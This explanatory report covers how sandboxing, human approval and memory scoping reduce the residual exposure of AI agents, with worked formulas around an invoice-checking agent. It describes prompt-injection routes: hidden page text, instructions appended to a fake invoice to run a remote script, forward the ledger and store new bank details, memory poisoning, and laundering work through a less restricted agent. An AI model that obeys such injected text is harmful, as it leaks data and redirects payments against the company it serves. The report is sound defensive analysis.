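# Residual exposure of AI agents: how far sandboxing, human approval and memory scoping reduce it, and how that is estimated

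## What is residual exposure, and what do the three controls do?

Residual exposure is the share of a security threat that remains after safeguards, or controls, are applied. This report applies the term to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run code, send messages, look things up and store notes for later. An attacker could exploit any of these abilities. Each control reduces what an attacker can reach, but few eliminate it, so anyone who deploys an agent has to estimate what remains. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to do this for one agent action at a time. The method rates each control against each threat, then multiplies together the shares of the threat that get past each control.

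A company that buys parts from a few hundred suppliers might use an agent in its accounts department to check invoices, which arrive by email as PDF files. The agent reads each invoice, writes and runs a short script to compare the amounts with the purchase orders, and emails the supplier if something does not match. It also keeps notes between sessions, such as which supplier bills in euros, which one always leaves out the order number, and which bank account each of them uses. Agents like this are a common example in the security literature. Tripathi and colleagues motivate their work with an internal audit agent that checks invoices against purchase orders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that handles procurement approvals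 and correspondence with vendors.

### Three ways the invoice agent can do harm

The agent's scripts are meant to add up columns of figures. Unexpected code execution means the agent runs something else, such as a script that searches the disk for saved passwords and uploads them. The company can't switch off code execution, because the agent needs it to do its job. The damage depends mostly on what the machine running the script can reach.

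A harmful external action, one that does damage outside the company, doesn't require malicious code. Through normal use of its email tool, an agent can send one supplier's negotiated prices to a competitor or confirm to a fraudster that the next payment will go to a new account, and the email can't be unsent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every step ran under the agent's own trusted identity.

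Memory poisoning and memory leakage both involve the agent's stored notes. In poisoning, a false entry gets into the notes, such as an invoice's claim that a supplier's account number has changed, and the agent acts on it later. In leakage, a true entry reaches someone who should not see it, as when the discount agreed with one supplier appears in an email to another. Poisoning is hard to trace because of the delay: by the time the agent acts on the false entry, the invoice it came from has probably been archived. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point.

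The Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the software security non-profit OWASP (2025) has separate entries for unexpected code execution and memory poisoning. Its closest entry to harmful external action is the one on tool misuse. It lists a known case for each of the three: AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, for code execution; Amazon's assistant Q for tool misuse; and Google's Gemini for memory poisoning.

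### Prompt injection as a common route

An attacker could cause each of these harms separately, but prompt injection can lead to all of them. It hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as though its user had given them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the indirect form. It gives the example of a web page with white text on a white background, which a person can't see but the agent receives with the rest of the page.

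The attack works because a language model takes in its operator's instructions, its user's request and the supplier's invoice as one run of text. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, traces prompt injection to this lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Developers try to add the separation afterwards by training models to rank instructions above data or by marking which text is data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects that these methods impose the distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with real authority that an outsider can manipulate into acting on the outsider's behalf. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*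 (2026) describes the same mismatch in terms of authority. The user has authority over the agent and the external source has none, yet the source's text ends up steering what the agent does.

For the invoice agent, the malicious text does not need to be hidden. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that human attackers repeatedly used a plausible bill with an amount and payment details, and appended their instruction at the bottom. This needs no role-play or jailbreak preamble, because the malicious request resembles the ordinary follow-up to a bill. One such PDF could contain instructions to run a "reconciliation script" from an outside address, forward the supplier ledger, and remember new bank details for future payments, which would combine three threat classes in a single attack.

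An agent can cause harm without an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent may pursue a harmless request in a way its user did not intend. A badly written script can delete the purchase orders just as a malicious one can. Injection is the harder case, though, because an attacker chooses the input.

The Frontier Model Forum repeats a rule of thumb, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", that the risk to private data rises sharply when an agent has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. One proposed remedy is to forbid any agent from having all three, but the invoice agent has all three and would do its job poorly without them. The company therefore has to manage what an injection can do once it succeeds. This fits the view of the NCSC official, quoted by The Record, who wrote that such attacks "will remain a residual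 risk".

### Where each control acts

A language model produces text that proposes an action, such as sending an email or running a script, and the surrounding software, called the runtime, carries it out. Controls can act at several points in this process. In the loop that Tripathi and colleagues describe, the runtime first assembles the material the model will see, including stored notes. The model then proposes a step. The runtime checks the proposal according to its kind (a tool call, a call to another agent or a memory write) and then executes it, refuses it, asks a person to approve it or asks for an alternative. Finally, the runtime records the decision.

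Memory scoping limits which stored information the agent can read or write, for whom and for how long. Before the model proposes anything, the runtime decides which notes to load. In Tripathi and colleagues' version, a note or document qualifies only if its confidentiality class is permitted, the user has access to it, it falls within the agent's area, and the purpose of the request is allowed. When the model proposes to save something, the runtime also checks the new note's confidentiality class, owner, scope and expiry date, and whether a cleaning step would alter its text. For the invoice agent, this could mean that notes about one supplier load only while the agent handles that supplier's invoices, which directly limits leakage. Poisoning is harder to limit, because none of the five conditions on writing tests whether a note is true. A false note saying "the account number has changed"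 could satisfy all of them.

Human approval holds a proposed action until a person permits it. For example, a clerk sees a draft email and the recipient's address, then approves or refuses the email. Tripathi and colleagues pair this control with high-impact external actions. The pairing makes sense because such actions are often irreversible, and a person can read an email before it is sent. CyberScoop reports that under the six agencies' guidance, the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker steering the agent through a poisoned invoice could have it classify its own email as routine.

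Sandboxing acts last, when the code runs, by restricting the script's access to files, network and credentials. The invoice agent's sandbox might hold the day's invoices and purchase orders, with no saved passwords and no network connection. A malicious script may still start, but it has access to little worth stealing and no way to send it anywhere. This containment doesn't depend on recognising the attack, as human review does. Sandboxing mainly addresses unexpected code execution, and Tripathi and colleagues list it for that threat alongside two related controls, a set of permitted commands and a block on network traffic.

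### Likelihood, impact and exposure

The invoice agent's risk combines several quantities that can change independently, and Tripathi and colleagues insist on keeping them separate.

Likelihood is the chance that a given threat is relevant to, or arises in, a particular action. It is higher when the agent runs a script after reading a PDF from an unknown sender than when it reformats a date. Impact is how much damage the threat would cause. Tripathi and colleagues record impact along several dimensions, such as confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy and legal compliance, and let each company weight them by its own priorities. For example, a company may mind a corrupted ledger far more than a leaked discount.

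The method counts an agent's exposure to a threat without any controls as 1. At that level, the malicious script runs with all the rights of the accounts server. Residual exposure is the share that remains after applying the controls in force for that action, so it lies between 0 and 1. Which controls are in force depends on the agent's security profile, its assigned level of strictness. If the controls together remove nine-tenths of the exposure to unexpected code execution, the residual exposure is 0.1.

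A small residual exposure can still leave a large residual risk, because risk also depends on likelihood and impact. A tenth of a threat that could redirect a month of payments may be worse than the whole of a threat that misfiles a receipt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk remaining after security measures, which matches the usage here. But NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) uses "exposure" to mean likelihood and impact combined. A reader who applies that meaning to Tripathi and colleagues' residual exposure will count likelihood and impact twice.

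Common definitions of the threats can cause a similar problem. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes unexpected code execution as agents generating or running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. Because this definition includes the lack of controls, adding a sandbox and a reviewer eliminates the threat by definition and leaves no residual exposure to estimate.

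The risk an agent would pose with no controls is hard to observe. NIST notes that an organisation has typically taken at least small steps against a risk already, so the usual term is "current risk". Suppose a company estimates the likelihood of malicious code from last year's incident log. If its sandbox was running all year, the log already reflects the sandbox's effect, and crediting the sandbox again makes the agent look safer than it is. Tripathi and colleagues propose updating likelihood from incidents and red-team tests (attacks staged by the defenders), which seems to create the same problem unless someone records which controls were in force each time. Counting attempted attacks would avoid it, though attempts are easier to miss than damage.

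Incident counts are a limited guide to exposure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported in August 2026 that practitioners had ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's separate list for language-model applications for the third year running, although relatively few incidents had been recorded. Either most attacks go unrecorded or the practitioners are weighing the damage a successful attack could do. The ranking alone doesn't show whether it reflects the frequency of attacks or their severity.

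### Why effectiveness belongs to a control and a threat together

How well a sandbox works depends on the threat. The invoice agent's sandbox protects well against a script that hunts for passwords, but it may do nothing to stop the agent from sending a fraudulent email, because the company's email tool runs outside the sandbox and the agent has permission to send email. Tripathi and colleagues therefore give each control a separate effectiveness rating for each threat class. The entries below are rough judgements based on how the invoice agent's parts fit together, not measurements.

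| Control | Malicious script | Harmful email | False or leaked note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Strong, if the sandbox holds no passwords and has no network | None, if the email tool runs outside it | Little, if the notes lie outside it too |
| Human approval | Weak, unless the clerk reads code | Strong when the recipient or request looks odd | Weak: the clerk sees the email and not the note behind it |
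| Memory scoping | Little | Some: the agent cannot send a note it never loaded | Stronger against leaks than against plausible false notes |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that cannot send email and so cannot be hijacked into sending it. Removing the email tool would eliminate the risk of harmful emails, but the malicious script would be just as dangerous to the accounts server's files.

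Chu goes much further, dividing an agent into seven layers, including memory and tool execution, and presenting a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack confined to another. This supports rating each pair of control and attack separately, but zero is probably too low for a working estimate. The theorem covers only detection, and a sandbox reduces harm without detecting anything. Real attacks also cross layers. A false bank account in the agent's notes is a memory problem until the agent drafts an email about it, when a clerk who happens to know the supplier might stop it. The rating for human approval against memory poisoning should therefore be small but above zero, and it would change if the approval screen showed the clerk which note the agent had relied on.

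## How does the formula turn control estimates into residual exposure?

The table above rates the invoice agent's controls in words, which the company has to replace with numbers before it can calculate anything. Tripathi and colleagues rate each control's effectiveness against a threat from 0, if it removes none of the exposure, to 1, if it removes all of it. Two formulas then give the residual exposure and the residual risk.

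### Multiplying what gets past

Suppose attackers try 1,000 times to get the invoice agent to run a malicious script. Someone who can read code checks each script before it runs and rejects half of the malicious ones, so 500 reach the sandbox. The sandbox contains 80% of those, and the other 100 cause damage. The residual exposure is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or one-tenth of the original threat.

The formula multiplies the controls' bypass probabilities, meaning the share of attacks each one lets through, because a control acts only on what reaches it. Adding the two effectiveness figures would give 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, an impossible 130% of attacks stopped, because the sum counts some scripts as stopped by the sandbox when the reviewer had already refused them. The order of the controls doesn't change the result. The calculation assumes that the sandbox is as effective against scripts the reviewer missed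 as against malicious scripts in general, containing 80% of them in both cases. This assumption of independence often doesn't hold.

For any number of controls, Tripathi and colleagues write the rule like this:

ψ_z(a, s, c) = ∏ (1 − ε_z,m), for every control m in C(a, c, p_eff)

Here ψ_z (psi) is the residual exposure to threat class z, such as unexpected code execution. Each control is labelled m, and ε_z,m (epsilon) is its effectiveness against that threat, so 1 − ε_z,m is its bypass probability. The sign ∏ means "multiply these together". The result depends on the proposed action a, the state s of the run so far, and the context c, which includes who made the request and what the agent may access. C(a, c, p_eff) is the set of controls in force for that action, and p_eff is the effective profile, the strictest of the security profiles that apply.

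A control with no effect on a threat contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the result unchanged. If any control has an effectiveness of 1, the residual exposure is zero regardless of the other controls, so a company should think hard before giving a control that value.

High ratings also need to be estimated more carefully than low ones, because an error of one percentage point changes the residual exposure much more. Raising a control's rating from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the residual exposure, as much as adding a new control rated 0.50 would. Raising a rating from 0.20 to 0.21 cuts the residual exposure by just over 1%.

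### From exposure to risk

The second formula brings in likelihood and impact:

Risk(a, s, c) = ∑ q_z(a, s, c) × (ω · I_z(a, s, c)) × ψ_z(a, s, c), for every threat class z

The sign ∑ means that the terms after it are added up. q_z is the likelihood of threat z, a number between 0 and 1. I_z is a list of impact scores, one for each kind of damage, and ω (omega) is the company's list of weights for them. The dot between them means that each score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. If a malicious script scores 50 for confidentiality, 40 for integrity and 20 for availability, and the company gives the first two a weight of 1 and availability a weight of 0.5, the impact is 50 + 40 + 10, or 100.

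Tripathi and colleagues use the result mainly to rank actions that the rules already permit. The runtime picks the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting penalties for risk and cost. For example, an agent that has found a mismatch might either email the supplier (usefulness 10, risk 1.3) or put the query in a clerk's queue (usefulness 8, risk 0.2), at the same cost. If the company subtracts one point of usefulness per point of risk, the email scores higher, 8.7 to 7.8. If it subtracts three points, the queue scores higher, 7.4 to 6.1.

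The runtime can also refuse an action whose risk score is above a ceiling. But a low score never permits a forbidden action, because the hard rules about access and approval apply separately. This limits the harm a bad estimate can do, though a bad estimate can still lead the agent to choose the worse of two permitted actions.

### The invoice agent in numbers

Every number in this example is invented. The company wants to score the handling of one invoice from a sender it has never dealt with. The script, the email and the saved note are strictly separate actions, each with its own score, but this example treats them as one to keep the arithmetic short.

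Two ratings are higher than the earlier table suggests because the set-up is slightly different. A colleague who reads code now checks the scripts, so human approval gives some protection against malicious ones. Some harmful external actions would come from a script contacting the outside world directly, so the sandbox blocks a few of them.

| Threat | Sandboxing | Human approval | Memory scoping | Residual exposure (ψ) |
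|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected code execution | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Harmful external action | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.216 |
| Memory poisoning | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 |

The company then supplies a likelihood and an impact for each threat. Multiplying them gives the risk with no controls, and multiplying that risk by ψ gives the residual risk.

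| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk with no controls | Risk with all three controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected code execution | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Harmful external action | 0.10 | 60 | 6.0 | 1.30 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.02 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | 12.6 | 2.16 |

Risk falls by about 83%. Code execution's share of the total drops from 40% to 23%, while external action's share rises from 48% to 60%, because the company has two decent controls against malicious scripts and only one against harmful emails.

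Memory poisoning has the highest residual exposure (ψ) of the three threats but contributes the least risk. A company that looked only at ψ would work on the agent's notes next, when it should work on the emails. Even a perfect sandbox that eliminated code execution would reduce risk by only 0.50. Raising human approval from 0.70 to 0.80 against harmful external actions would reduce it by 0.43, which is nearly as much and may be much easier.

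### What each control is worth

Su's *An Overview of Economic Approaches to Information Security Management* defines the benefit of a security control as the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. When a company has several controls, the benefit of each depends on which others are already in place. The company can compare each control with having no controls, or it can start with sandboxing, human approval and memory scoping all in place and estimate how the expected loss would change if it removed one.

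| Control | Risk it removes on its own | Risk it removes when the other two are in place |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | 5.20 | 2.32 |
| Human approval | 6.86 | 3.56 |
| Memory scoping | 1.80 | 1.22 |

The middle column adds up to 13.86, which is more than the original 12.6 points of risk. Overlap is again the cause, because a script that the reviewer refuses and the sandbox would have contained counts towards both. Three vendors could each quote an accurate figure from that column, and a buyer who added the figures together would conclude that the agent's remaining risk was below zero.

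The right-hand column is the one to use when deciding whether to keep a control. If staff time for human approval costs the equivalent of 4 points per invoice, a reduction of 6.86 points would justify it, but a reduction of 3.56 would not. The company may not have to drop approval entirely, though, because 3.02 of the 3.56 points come from checking external actions. Reviewing scripts saves only 0.50, since the sandbox already deals with most of the malicious ones, so the company could release the employee who reads code and keep the clerk who reads emails.

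Memory scoping reduces exposure the least in both columns, but it keeps about two-thirds of its stand-alone effect when the other controls are present, while sandboxing keeps less than half. Memory scoping keeps more of its effect because the other two controls do almost nothing to reduce exposure from poisoned notes.

### What the share is a share of

A residual exposure of 0.10 has no unit, so the company needs to know whether it has estimated a share of attempts or a share of damage.

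On one reading, 10 of every 100 malicious scripts succeed completely and the other 90 achieve nothing. On another, the reviewer refuses 50 and the other 50 run inside the sandbox, where each does a fifth of the damage it would have done on the accounts server. If a fully successful script has an impact of 100 points, the expected loss is 10 points per attempt on either reading. But the company would probably prepare quite differently for a 100-point loss in one of every ten attempts than for a 20-point loss in half of them.

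The distinction matters even more when attackers try repeatedly. Invoices cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker has little reason to stop at one. If each attempt independently has a 0.10 chance of succeeding, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.88. To keep that chance below 10%, the company would need a residual exposure of about 0.005, roughly a twentieth of its current level. Sending exactly the same script 20 times would help the attacker less, since a sandbox that contained it once will probably contain it again.

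The chance of a successful script is lower over 20 invoices than over 20 attempts, because in the example only one in 20 invoices from an unknown sender brings an attempt at code execution. The chance is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, per invoice and about 0.10 over 20 invoices. A reported "residual exposure of 0.10" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to an attempt, an action or a month of work.

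### Crediting a control once or at every attempt

The same difficulty comes up in ordinary computer security. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) estimate how often attackers will exploit known software flaws in a particular organisation. They start from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. They then multiply that probability by one minus the effectiveness of each applicable control, as Tripathi and colleagues do for agents. They also match controls to threats in a similar way, crediting a network control only against flaws that attackers exploit over the network.

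A 30-day probability may cover many separate attempts. Multiplying it once by the bypass probability gives the control a single chance to block all of them together. With a likelihood of 0.9 and an effectiveness of 0.9, this leaves 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Shaffer and Voicu also give the formula for a control that meets each attempt separately:

Residual likelihood = 1 − (1 − likelihood)^(1 − effectiveness)

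With the same inputs, this gives 1 − 0.1^0.1, or about 0.21, which is more than twice the probability of a successful attack on the organisation that the simpler calculation gives.

Counting successful attacks makes the gap easier to understand. If attacks arrive at random at a steady rate, a 0.9 probability of at least one success in 30 days means an average of 2.3 successes. A control that stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed reduces that average to 0.23, and the probability of at least one success to 0.21. The shortcut is wrong because 0.9 is the probability of one or more successes, and blocking one attack doesn't help much if another succeeds.

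For rare threats, the two methods nearly agree. With a likelihood of 0.05 and the same control, crediting the control once gives 0.0050 and crediting it at each attempt gives 0.0051. The choice of method also makes little difference in the invoice example, because the highest likelihood there is 0.10. For harmful external actions, the first method leaves a probability of 0.0216 and the second leaves 0.0225.

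The shortcut becomes a problem when it is applied to a whole month or year, because the likelihood of at least one attack then approaches 1. Shaffer and Voicu note that their single-credit version can understate the residual, but they keep it because it is easier to compute. That seems reasonable for an agent scored one action at a time. For an annual figure, it would be better to reduce the expected number of successful attacks and then convert the result to a probability.

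### Older versions of the same product

Multiplying likelihood by impact to estimate risk long predates AI agents. In *How Much Is Enough?*, Soo Hoo traces its use in computer security to a 1979 guideline from the US National Bureau of Standards, which proposed a measure called annual loss expectancy. An analyst lists the harmful outcomes, multiplies the cost of each by the number of times it happens in a year, and adds up the results. The formula has no term for safeguards, so an analyst comparing two sets of them has to estimate the costs and frequencies again for each.

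Soo Hoo objects that frequent small losses and rare large ones can produce the same total, even though a company may be able to live with the small losses and be ruined by a large one. The risk formula for agents has the same weakness. A 1% chance of losing 100 points and a 50% chance of losing 2 points both count as 1. The weights ω help only a little, because they set the relative importance of different kinds of damage, such as leaks and outages, but don't make one huge loss count for more than many small ones with the same total.

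Soo Hoo's fuller model is in a working paper from 2000, also called *How Much Is Enough?*, which criticises the first generation of computer-risk modellers for their "binary view of security". Braun (2002), in *Information Security Risk Analysis and Decision Modelling*, a student paper from Amsterdam, reproduces the model's loss formula. For one kind of bad event it looks like this:

Annual loss = F × D × ∏ (1 − E_f × I)(1 − E_d × I), for every safeguard

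F is how often the event happens each year before any new safeguards, and D is the damage it does each time. E_f is the fraction by which a safeguard reduces the frequency, and E_d is the fraction by which it reduces the damage. I is 1 if the company's chosen policy includes the safeguard and 0 if it does not. When I is 0, both brackets equal 1 and the safeguard has no effect on the result, just like an inactive control in the agent formula. Adding the results for all the bad events gives the annual loss expectancy under that policy.

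So computer security was using a product of one-minus factors, each of which could be turned on or off, about 26 years before Tripathi and colleagues applied it to agents. The older version also handles the invoice agent's sandbox better, because it separates reductions in frequency from reductions in damage. The company could enter the reviewer as reducing the frequency of malicious scripts by 0.50 and the sandbox as reducing their damage by 0.80. The expected loss would be the same as before, but anyone who later wanted to calculate the chance of at least one script getting through would know to multiply the frequency by 0.50, not 0.10.

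Soo Hoo reports that, with publicly available data, the model justified only the cheapest additional safeguards. He calls this conclusion "very weak" because the data were anecdotal and many security experts thought they understated computer crime. Braun adds that the model ignores correlation between safeguards.

One way to handle doubtful numbers is to ask how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. Braun describes Soo Hoo's search for "cross-over" points, the input values at which a different policy becomes the best one. The invoice company could do the same with its threats. Harmful external action is the largest remaining risk if its likelihood is above about 0.04. Below that, code execution is the largest. The company would therefore want to rule out a likelihood of 0.03, but it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.08 or 0.12.

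Engineers who design chemical plants use almost the same arithmetic, which they call layer of protection analysis. The example in slides from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2019) is a propane vessel that might have a pressure safety valve, an automatic shutdown at high pressure and a high-integrity shutdown. The analysis starts with the number of times a year that something goes wrong, such as the pressure rising too high, and multiplies it by each layer's probability of failure on demand. This probability, the chance that the layer does not work when needed, is the same quantity as 1 − ε.

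As an invented example, suppose the pressure rises too high once every ten years, the valve fails one time in 100 and the shutdown fails one time in ten. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. "On demand" means that failures are counted per rise in pressure, and each layer either works or fails each time. The agent formula doesn't specify what its failures are counted per.

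The CCPS slides also include the question of how many safeguards the propane vessel requires, which means running the calculation backwards from a target. The invoice company could do the same. Suppose it will accept a residual risk of 1 point per invoice and currently has 2.16. Code execution and memory poisoning together account for 0.86, so harmful external actions would have to fall from 1.30 to 0.14. A fourth control would need to stop at least about 89% of the harmful actions that get past the first three, which is an effectiveness of 0.89. None of the company's existing controls is rated that high against any threat. It might be cheaper to prevent the agent from emailing unknown senders.

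## How does the security profile decide which controls count?

The invoice agent's residual exposure to harmful external actions is 0.216 if sandboxing, human approval and memory scoping are all in force when it sends an email. If the company lets emails go out without a clerk's approval, the clerk's rating of 0.70 does not count, because the formula includes only the controls in force. Tripathi and colleagues define this active set, C(a, c, p_eff), by the action, its context and the effective profile.

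The action matters because a script runs in the sandbox, while an email may wait for a clerk's approval. The context, which also records whether anyone has approved the action, can change during a run. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a call may be valid as a task's first step but not as its fiftieth. If the agent changes an email's recipient after a clerk has approved the email, the approval shouldn't count for the new version.

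The profile supplies the company's standing rules about which safeguards each kind of action needs.

### Four levels of strictness

Tripathi and colleagues define four profiles, from Low to VeryHigh.

| Profile | Tools | Memory and data | Actions that need approval | Logging and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Built-in tools with safe defaults | Short-lived memory, no sensitive documents | None by default | Basic logs |
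| Medium | Approved tools, few links to other software | Retention limits, redaction, documents sorted by sensitivity | Destructive actions | Tool inputs and costs, a budget for each run |
| High | Only listed tools and links | Limited memory, strict data classes | External side effects and writes | A record of every step, rate limits, anomaly detection |
| VeryHigh | Deterministic tools for regulated actions | Sanitized knowledge only, strict retention | All regulated or external actions | Records nobody can alter, fixed budgets, alerts |

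A higher security profile adds safeguards but doesn't give the agent more permissions. Running the invoice agent at VeryHigh wouldn't let it open the payroll files, because access depends on separate rules about the user, the agent and the data.

The profiles are less precise than the formula requires. In the approval column, High and VeryHigh require approval for the agent's emails, while Low and Medium normally don't. But a more detailed version in the paper's appendix requires approval only for "most external actions" at VeryHigh. A company would have to decide which kinds of email need approval, since approval contributes a factor of 0.30 if it is in force and 1 if it isn't. The profile definitions don't mention sandboxing, but Tripathi and colleagues give an example elsewhere in which a finding of unexpected code execution leads to a sandbox and a minimum profile of High or VeryHigh.

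### The strictest profile wins

Several people in a company may have a say in how strict an agent should be. Tripathi and colleagues combine their choices like this:

p_eff = p_platform ⊔ p_team ⊔ p_user ⊔ p_agent ⊔ p_publication

The effective profile is the strictest of five profiles, which come from the platform that runs the company's agents, the team, the user, the agent's own configuration, and the review that allowed other applications to use the agent. A join, written ⊔, combines them by returning the stricter of two profiles at a time. If the platform and the agent are set to Medium, the team and the user to Low, and the review to High, the effective profile is High.

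Adding a sixth profile could raise this result but never lower it. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) contains a similar theorem about permissions. An action goes ahead only if every policy permits it, so a new policy can only narrow what an agent may do, and a denial at any level is final.

The publication profile prevents changes made after a review from taking effect until another review approves them. For example, if someone resets the published invoice agent from High to Medium, the reviewed High profile stays in force until then.

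The cascade can't correct a set of choices that are all too lax, because five Low settings produce a Low result. *AgentKernel* (2026) raises the same objection to policy-based systems in general, which have no independent way to detect that an overly permissive policy is silently granting too much access. The cascade also requires all profiles to be ranked in a single order. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical profile and a privacy-critical one may have no natural order. A company with both would probably need a combined profile containing the safeguards of each.

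### Passing work to another agent

An agent could escape a strict profile by handing its work to an agent with a looser one, which Tripathi and colleagues call profile laundering. Surapani and colleagues describe a case that could easily involve the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service carries out the request.

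Under Tripathi and colleagues' rules, when one agent delegates to another, the second agent works under the stricter of their two profiles. It can use only the tools and memory that both agents may use, and it gets the smaller of their budgets. A delegated action needs approval if either agent would need approval for it. In one of their test sketches, a planning agent with a High profile and search and write tools calls a worker with a Low profile that also has email. The worker then runs under the High profile and loses the email tool because the planner doesn't have it.

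Tripathi and colleagues compared these rules with a system that checked only user roles and lists of permitted tools. The simpler system weakened the profile in 31 of 188 cases, and theirs weakened it in none. The same team wrote both the rules and the test workload, so the result is better evidence that the software follows its rules than that it would withstand an outside attacker.

An agent acting on a malicious invoice might claim more authority than it has, so *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) has the control layer outside the model calculate the receiving agent's permitted actions at each handover. *AgentKernel* compares a new agent's capabilities with a signed record of its parent's before creating it, so even a badly written policy can't give the new agent capabilities its parent lacks.

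Narrowing permissions doesn't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential price list and then sending an email. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds explicit bans on such combinations. In the domains it evaluated, three to nine banned pairs and up to eight bans on longer combinations were enough. It also tests its delegation rules in 99 scenarios, with chains two to eight levels deep.

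Inheriting a profile also preserves the list of controls but not their effectiveness. For example, a clerk who reviews an email drafted by a second agent may not see the invoice that prompted it. Approval would still be in force, but the company estimated its rating of 0.70 for a clerk who had more information.

### The same email under different profiles

In the earlier example, harmful external actions carried a risk of 6.0 points before any controls. The table below shows how that risk changes with the set of active controls. The table assigns controls to profiles for illustration only. Tripathi and colleagues don't tie sandboxing to a full set of profiles, and their Low profile already limits how long memory lasts.

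| Illustrative profile | Controls in force | Residual exposure (ψ) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 1 | 6.00 |
| Medium | Sandboxing and memory scoping | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 4.32 |
| High | Sandboxing, memory scoping and human approval | 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.216 | 1.30 |

Residual exposure can't rise from one row to the next if a stricter profile only adds controls and the existing ratings stay the same. Each added control multiplies ψ by its bypass probability, which is between 0 and 1, so ψ can't increase.

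Tripathi and colleagues prove that adding a profile to the cascade can't lower the effective profile, but not that a higher profile always means a lower ψ. That requires both of the conditions above. For example, if VeryHigh replaced the clerk with an automatic check of the recipient's address, rated 0.50, the residual exposure would be 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36, which is higher than under High.

Changing the profile can also change the ratings. If a stricter profile sends the clerk so many more requests that approval's effectiveness drops from 0.70 to 0.50, ψ again rises to 0.36. Tripathi and colleagues list overwhelmed approvers as a separate threat class, so extra approvals could add to the total risk in a second way. A high profile also offers little protection if the system mislabels an outgoing email as internal, because the email may then lose several controls at once.

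### Rules first, then the score

The runtime checks the hard rules before it uses any of these numbers. The user must have the necessary authority, and the tool, the data and the cost must be permitted. The action must have any approval it needs, and the system must be able to record it. The agent also can't spend most of its budget without saving some usable work. If the action fails any of these checks, the runtime won't carry it out, even if its risk score is zero.

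The runtime then compares the score with the ceiling, ρ_max(p), the highest risk the profile allows, and ranks the actions that remain.

Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction between rules and scores. A company might ban sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval, whatever the estimated risk. If the rules permit an action, a score could determine whether it needs additional approval or more detailed logging.

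A stricter profile can therefore add controls and lower the ceiling at the same time. Suppose the ceiling is 5 points at Medium and 2 at High. The email passes at Medium with a risk of 4.32. That score would fail at High, but approval lowers the risk to 1.30, so the email passes there too. These ceilings are invented. Tripathi and colleagues don't give values, but suggest that a company can set its ceilings conservatively while its risk estimates are immature.

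### What an overrated control can do

The email passes at High because the company rated approval at 0.70. If clerks actually stop only 40% of harmful emails, the residual risk is 6.0 × 0.72 × 0.60 = 2.59, and the ceiling of 2 should have excluded the email. The runtime cannot detect this error because it uses only the rating that the company entered.

With the other inputs fixed, the email's risk stays under the ceiling if approval's effectiveness is at least about 0.54. The company therefore needs good evidence that clerks catch more than about half of the harmful emails, but it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.65 or 0.75. Even with approval's effectiveness at 0.70, the risk would exceed the ceiling if the likelihood were above about 0.15 instead of the assumed 0.10.

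Even if approval is overrated at 0.99, the hard rules still stop the agent from emailing a blocked address or skipping a required approval. But an overestimate can put an action's score under the ceiling when it should be above it. No later check would catch that mistake, because Tripathi and colleagues define any action that satisfies the rules and has a low enough score as admissible.

They call the risk model "a calibration layer rather than the foundation of safety", because they don't expect a platform to estimate the risk of every action perfectly. A company following this advice would write rules against anything it can't tolerate. If changing a supplier's bank details without a phone call is unacceptable, the agent's permission to change them shouldn't depend on whether someone rated approval at 0.40 or 0.70.

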